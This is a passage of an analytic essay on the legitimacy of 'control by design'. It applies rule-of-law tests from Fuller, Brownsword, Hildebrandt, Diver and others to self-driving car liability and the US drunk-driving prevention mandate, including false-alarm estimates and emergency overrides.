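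The risk of a new moral crumple zone is greatest when the car hands back control. A person who has been reading for an hour may have to understand a confusing situation in seconds, and if she fails, the law can treat her as the driver again. Whether this is fair depends on how much warning the car gives and how easy the situation is to grasp. The general safety standard gives only limited guidance on this. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* quotes the requirement that authorised vehicles be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which concerns how the car drives more than what can reasonably be expected of the person taking over.

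Much of this division of duties is not yet in force. The immunity did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024, and in 2025 the government expected to implement the Act fully from the second half of 2027. Under a part of the Act implemented early, companies have been able since May 2026 to apply for permits to carry passengers without a driver. Popa (2026) reported in September, in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, that this route was still unused. London's first robotaxi service, which uses Wayve's technology and takes bookings through Uber, operates under an ordinary private hire licence, so the law requires a human driver.

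Public authorities will have duties of their own when driverless services begin. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) discusses the criteria for consenting to these services, including road danger, accessibility and how the cars interact with emergency services. Until the services begin, the person in the front seat of a London robotaxi has much the same job as the safety driver in Arizona. She watches a car that does most of the driving, and she is held responsible if she fails to step in.

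## When control by design is acceptable

Britain has largely settled who is responsible for the design of self-driving cars, but whether a design should be imposed at all is a separate question. Legal theorists have proposed several tests for this, many of which draw on the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller told the story of a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, for example by keeping his rules secret or changing them too often. Fuller concluded that laws must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and that officials must apply them as announced.

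These requirements help people follow rules, but a lock works whether or not people choose to obey them. In *Technological management and the rule of law*, Brownsword (2016) nevertheless asks whether the spirit of the requirements might apply to technological management. Most of them still make sense there, though sometimes for a different reason.

### Fuller's requirements when nobody can disobey

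| Requirement | What it means for a law | What it could mean for a lock |
|---|---|---|
| General | The law covers kinds of conduct, not one person at a time. | Software can treat each person differently, so it should do so on a stated principle. |
| Public | People can find out what the law is. | People should know that the lock exists, although it works without their knowledge. |
| Prospective | The law applies only to future acts. | Nobody should use a device to undo what people have already lawfully done. |
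| Clear | People can understand the law. | People should be able to predict when the lock will stop them. |
| Consistent | Laws do not make contradictory demands. | Two devices should not trap a person between them. |
| Possible to obey | The law does not command the impossible. | Everyone entitled to pass should be able to satisfy the device. |
| Stable | The law does not change constantly. | Updates should not keep changing what people can do. |
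| Applied as announced | Officials follow the published law. | The code should match the rule that it is supposed to enforce. |

The requirement that laws be prospective matters for control by design because a company may be able to reverse something that has already happened, even though a lock cannot prevent it. Gavaghan describes how Amazon, during a dispute over publication rights in 2009, deleted electronic books from the Kindles of customers who had already bought them. A seller of printed books could only have stopped selling them and perhaps offered refunds. Amazon apologised and paid compensation to two school students who had lost the texts they were studying for an exam.

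The requirement that a rule be possible to obey changes the most. Nobody can disobey a perfect lock, but some people may be unable to do what it requires. A door that opens by fingerprint will keep out a bricklayer whose fingertips have worn smooth, even if he has a right to enter.

A secret speed cap, or one that changed every week, would fail Fuller's test, but a well-publicised and reliable lock would pass even if it enforced an unjust rule. Fuller also thought that governing by rules shows respect for people as responsible agents, able to understand a rule and answer for breaking it. A lock can meet all eight of his requirements without showing that respect, so passing the test is better evidence that a lock is predictable than that it is legitimate.

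### Brownsword's order of priorities

Brownsword's own test begins with what regulators must protect. In his 2019 article, he ranks their responsibilities in three tiers, and a higher tier always takes priority over a lower one.

Brownsword's top tier covers the conditions he calls the commons, such as food, shelter and protection from attack. People also need enough trust and predictability to make plans, and room to develop their own moral views. Brownsword illustrates the need for moral development with Vallor's thought experiment about an Athens whose laws work so smoothly that citizens hardly notice them. The citizens almost never do wrong, but they cannot explain why their conduct is good. The top tier would rule out a system of control that produced such people, however safe it kept them.

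The second tier protects the values that give a particular community its identity. A community committed to human dignity might insist that people can appeal an automated decision to a human, or that a person breaks bad news. Brownsword mentions a Californian hospital that used a robot with a doctor on its screen to tell a patient, Ernest Quintana, that he would soon die. A community might also keep human officials and ordinary rules for the most serious crimes instead of installing technology.

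The third tier covers trade-offs between ordinary interests, such as convenience and cost. For these, Brownsword requires an open public debate in which all views are heard, but a design fails only if it is so unreasonable that no rational regulator could adopt it in good faith.

He adds several conditions on how regulators use technological management. They must stay within the limits the community has agreed, and somebody must be clearly accountable when things go wrong. A design should restrict no more than the equivalent rule would. If the rule forbids drivers to use their phones, a device that also disabled passengers' phones would go too far. Regulators must not trap people. Locks imposed by private companies need public scrutiny, as do those imposed by the state.

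The ranking helps less when two interests belong to the same tier. Protection from drunk drivers and room for moral development are both part of the commons, and Brownsword acknowledges that an effective measure against drunk driving might damage moral development. He gives no formula for choosing between them. His demand for authorisation may therefore be the more useful part of the test, because it rules out a great deal that companies now do without asking anyone.

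### Being able to notice and object

In 2008 the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops proposed criteria for judging "normative technology", his term for technology that regulates conduct. They are based on the values of a democratic, constitutional state, including human rights, the rule of law and democracy. The criteria would count against a lock that worked perfectly but discriminated, or one whose makers were accountable to nobody. Because they are more a checklist than a ranking, someone applying them can identify a fault in a design but may still not know whether it is serious enough to reject the design.

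Hildebrandt's "legal protection by design" requires that the people subject to a constraint be able to detect it and contest it, if necessary in court. She distinguishes this from merely building compliance with the law into a device. An employee whose badge stops opening a storeroom, for example, would need to learn that the system had refused her and why, and have somewhere to complain. Under this test, a constraint is unacceptable if it is hidden or if nobody can examine its grounds, even if it is sensible.

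Diver (2022), in *Digisprudence*, turns similar ideas into requirements for the people who write code. Each responds to a feature that makes code a worrying kind of rule:

- Code applies rules rigidly, so designers should leave users some choice.
- It is opaque, so users should be able to find out who made it, what it is for and how it operates.
- It acts immediately, so designers should build in delay.
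- It can be hard to change, so designers should provide for oversight.

Contestability is the overarching requirement, and it includes giving courts the evidence they need to examine what a system did. Diver writes that code that is not legitimate "should not be released – full stop", and he would apply the requirements regardless of a product's commercial purpose.

That would cover many consumer products whose makers have never had to justify them. But if designers applied every requirement strictly, they could not build an automatic emergency brake. A car that is about to hit a child cannot wait for the driver to reflect. Delay makes more sense for a decision that can wait, such as cancelling someone's access to a building, than for one that must take effect within a second.

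### Leaving the law to developers

These tests assume that somebody can say what rule a device enforces. Almada (2023), in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures*, warns that legislators often let developers decide much of that rule. If a law requires a system to be "accurate enough" for its purpose, two developers might obey it and still subject the public to different rules. One may build the most accurate system possible, while the other accepts more errors so that users can understand the system.

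Supporters of control by design sometimes argue that it removes arbitrary decisions by officials. Almada replies that it lets designers make arbitrary decisions instead.

This gets worse over time. When a legislature changes a law, or a court reinterprets it, old software keeps applying the developers' original reading until somebody rewrites it. Rewriting it can be difficult in banks, hospitals and government offices, where systems may run for decades and the engineers who understood them may have retired or died. Software is open both to the danger that worried Fuller, rules that change too often, and to the one that worries Almada, rules that nobody can change.

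Almada's warning applies most strongly to automating standards that depend on context, such as a ban on hate speech, because what a society considers acceptable may change after developers finish the system. Even for these standards, he thinks legislators can reduce the danger by requiring developers to adopt practices that keep the system open to change.

### Where the tests disagree

The tests differ on whether a lock needs an override. Diver's requirement of choice suggests that it does, as does the right to the last word that Spiekermann and Pallas defend. Brownsword says a community may decide, after public debate, to keep an override, for example because a passenger in a driverless car might want to take control to rescue somebody. Hildebrandt's test is compatible with a lock that has no override, provided that people can challenge it afterwards, though winning in court later would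 do little for someone who had urgently needed to drive to hospital.

Gavaghan takes a middle course with a checklist, which Brownsword summarises. The criteria are whether a measure is visible, whether it is flexible, whether it only enforces rules that people have already agreed democratically, and whether its means of enforcement are unusually intrusive or inflexible. An override could provide flexibility, but so could a device that handles exceptions well.

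Scholars differ on which designs need to be justified. The American legal scholar Michael Rich, who wrote the 2013 article *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, uses the term "impossibility structures" only for action by the state, as Gavaghan points out. His term therefore excludes a supermarket trolley that locks at the edge of the car park, although Brownsword and Diver would both want the trolley's owner to justify the lock.

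Crimes also vary in how well a machine can recognise them. A sensor could in principle detect that a driver is over the legal blood alcohol limit. Theft depends on whether the owner agreed and what the taker intended, so a device that blocked every unusual removal of goods would stop many innocent people. Making a crime impossible is easier to justify where the law already defines the crime by a measurement and breaking that law is rarely right.

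Automatic emergency brakes prevent deaths without implying that the driver has done wrong, and few drivers regard them as a threat to their moral life, so some people think that safety measures like these need no such defence. They still need evidence that they work, because a car that brakes for no reason can cause a crash behind it. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in November American regulators proposed postponing tougher braking requirements from 2029 to 2031. The agency's head said the technology had progressed less than expected, while safety campaigners called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

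A device that classifies its user as a probable offender can humiliate or strand an innocent person. Besides evidence that the device is reliable, she needs a way to find out why it stopped her and to correct the mistake. Whether a device needs such an appeals procedure depends less on the purpose written into the law than on what the device does to the individual. A car that refuses to start because it classifies its owner as drunk needs one, even if the legislature calls it a safety feature, but a brake that intervenes for a second does not.

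### The American mandate on impaired driving

The United States Congress asked for such a car in November 2021. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act orders the government to issue a standard requiring new passenger cars to have technology to prevent drunk and impaired driving. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, describes the three kinds of system that would qualify. One monitors how a person drives and identifies whether she "may be impaired". Another detects whether her blood alcohol is at or above the limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre. The third combines the two.

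Each system must work passively, which the agency takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car. A court-ordered interlock would not qualify, because the driver has to blow into it. If it detects a problem, the system must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The definition does not mention emergencies or an override.

The Act required the agency to issue the standard by 15 November 2024, but allows an extension of up to three years. In its February 2026 report, the agency gave no date for a rule. It had found no commercially available technology that detected alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reports that the agency had still not proposed a rule by 24 October 2026. Carmakers therefore do not yet have to install any such technology.

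Opponents have tried to stop the mandate for anti-drunk-driving technology in cars. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against a proposal to cut off its funding (Burke, *US House rejects effort to defund mandate on anti-drunken driving tech in cars*). In June a House committee approved a spending bill that would block money for the rule (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’*, 2026). The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) objected that the amendment replaced a required regulation with only an option to study the technology. It also denied a rumour that the law authorises the government or anyone else to shut down cars remotely, as did Hughes (2026) in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*.

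### What Congress authorised

The mandate does well on democratic authorisation. An elected legislature passed it, the agency received more than 3,000 comments on its early plans, and the House has since voted on it again. Brownsword requires no more agreement than that, so the continuing argument is not a reason to reject the measure.

It is less clear what Congress authorised. Burke reports that it deliberately did not choose a technology, so that carmakers and regulators could find the best one. The agency therefore has to decide what counts as impairment, how many errors are acceptable and what the car should do when it detects impairment, and engineers will decide whatever the agency leaves open. Almada worries about this kind of delegation. American law limits it somewhat, because a safety standard must include an objective test so that manufacturers can know in advance whether a car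 will pass. The agency has built a prototype for such a test that imitates a drunk person's breath. But a sensor that passes with artificial breath could still misjudge real people, and the developers' choices would determine which ones.

Brownsword's objection to designs that restrict more than the equivalent rule also applies to the phrase "may be impaired". In its advance notice of January 2024, NHTSA used "impairment" to include drowsiness and distraction as well as alcohol, and acknowledged that telling these states apart was still a challenge. A car that would not start for tired drivers would go well beyond enforcing the law on drunk driving. The second option, which measures alcohol, fits Brownsword's condition and Fuller's requirement of clarity better than the first.

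### How many sober drivers would it stop?

The agency cites estimates that Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year and that there were 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is counted as one trip, only about one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver. A system that wrongly flags even a small share of sober drivers can therefore produce more false alarms than correct ones.

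Suppose every car had a sensor that caught 99.9 per cent of impaired drivers. It would stop about 127 million impaired trips a year and miss about 127,000. The table compares versions of this sensor that differ in how often they let a sober driver drive.

| Sober drivers correctly let through | Sober trips stopped each year | Sober share of all trips stopped | False alarms for a sober person making 1,000 trips a year |
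|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 227 million | 64% | 1 a year |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 15% | 1 in 10 years |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 2% | 1 in 100 years |

These illustrative figures combine estimates from different years and assume that errors are equally likely for every sober driver. A breath sensor would probably make more mistakes about people just below the limit than about people who had drunk nothing. Drunk drivers might also stop trying to drive once they knew the car would block them, which would increase the sober share of the drivers it blocked.

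The agency expects a device that is 99.9 per cent accurate to make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. That seems low, since 0.1 per cent of 227 billion is 227 million, though there would be fewer errors while only some cars had the device. The agency says it knows of no technology whose makers claim close to this accuracy.

The benefits could also be very large. Crashes involving a driver at or above the limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, and MADD cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the technology would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year. If it saved 10,000, the least accurate sensor in the table would stop about 23,000 sober trips for each life saved, and the most accurate about 230. Many people would accept either sensor if a false alarm meant waiting two minutes for another test, but they might reject the less accurate one if it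 meant spending the night in a car park. A second test would not always help, because whatever caused the false alarm, such as a drunk passenger's breath, could cause another.

### Appeals and emergencies

Thomas Massie, the Republican who proposed cutting the funding, asked how drivers could appeal once the car had classified them as unfit. He imagined someone who swerves in a snowstorm and ends up stranded at the roadside. His colleague Scott Perry said the mandate would punish everybody for what some people do. Preventing a car from starting is not legal punishment, since nobody convicts or fines the driver. But Massie's question is a good one, and Hildebrandt's and Diver's tests both require an answer to it.

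A workable answer would include telling the driver what the car had detected, offering a prompt second test, and giving her a record to use in a complaint. Keeping a record also raises a privacy problem. MADD reassures the public that the law does not authorise anyone to collect or share drivers' data, but if the car stored nothing, the driver could not prove that it had made a mistake. Storing the reading only in the car, where she could retrieve it, would protect her privacy and still let her complain. Her insurer or the police might then ask for it, so the rule would also have to settle who may demand it.

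In an emergency, there is no time to make a complaint. Imagine a woman who has had three glasses of wine at home, expecting to stay there, when a wildfire reaches her street. Driving drunk is dangerous, but staying may kill her. An unlimited override would let her escape, but any drunk driver could use it too. How much that matters depends partly on the error rate. If most of the people a car stops are sober, an override mainly corrects the car's mistakes, but if 98 per cent of them are drunk, it mainly helps people who should not be driving and are in a poor state to judge whether their reason is good enough.

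The words "prevent or limit" allow a compromise. A car could warn the driver and then allow a short journey at low speed. That might be enough for her to escape the fire, while making it unappealing to drive home from a bar. It would not suit every emergency, because someone fleeing an attacker may need to go faster, and a slow car can be a hazard on a fast road.

The problem is harder once the car is moving. The agency thinks preventing a car from setting off is probably effective, but warns that stopping one in a traffic lane could have serious unintended consequences. A system that first detects possible impairment at 70 mph should not simply switch off the engine. Brownsword's first priority supports this limit, since a device installed to protect life should not endanger the driver by stopping the car in traffic.

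### When the car does start

A driver whose car starts still has a duty not to drive drunk. Sensors will miss some people, and the agency's 2024 definition of impairment left out drugs, so a car might start for somebody who had taken a strong sedative. Utah's legal limit is below 0.08, so a driver there at 0.06 could pass the federal device's check and still commit an offence.

Brownsword's condition against traps complicates this. He argues that if people may generally assume that whatever a managed environment lets them do is lawful, regulators should not penalise them for relying on that assumption in good faith. A driver slightly over the limit might say that she trusted the car. The legal publisher JD Supra notes that courts have yet to settle the questions the mandate raises about the liability of manufacturers and drivers. The fairest solution is to tell drivers clearly that they may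 be unfit to drive even if the car starts, so that they do not make the assumption in the first place. A driver who knew she had drunk heavily would then have no excuse, and a manufacturer that advertised its sensor as a guarantee would share the blame.

Even what the car displays affects this duty. Diver's requirement that users can see how a system operates might be a reason to show the driver her alcohol reading every time. But some people would treat a reading of 0.07 as permission to drive, or as room for another drink. The car could instead show the reading only when it prevented someone from driving. A driver stopped by mistake would then have the information she needed, and other drivers would not have a number to drink up to.
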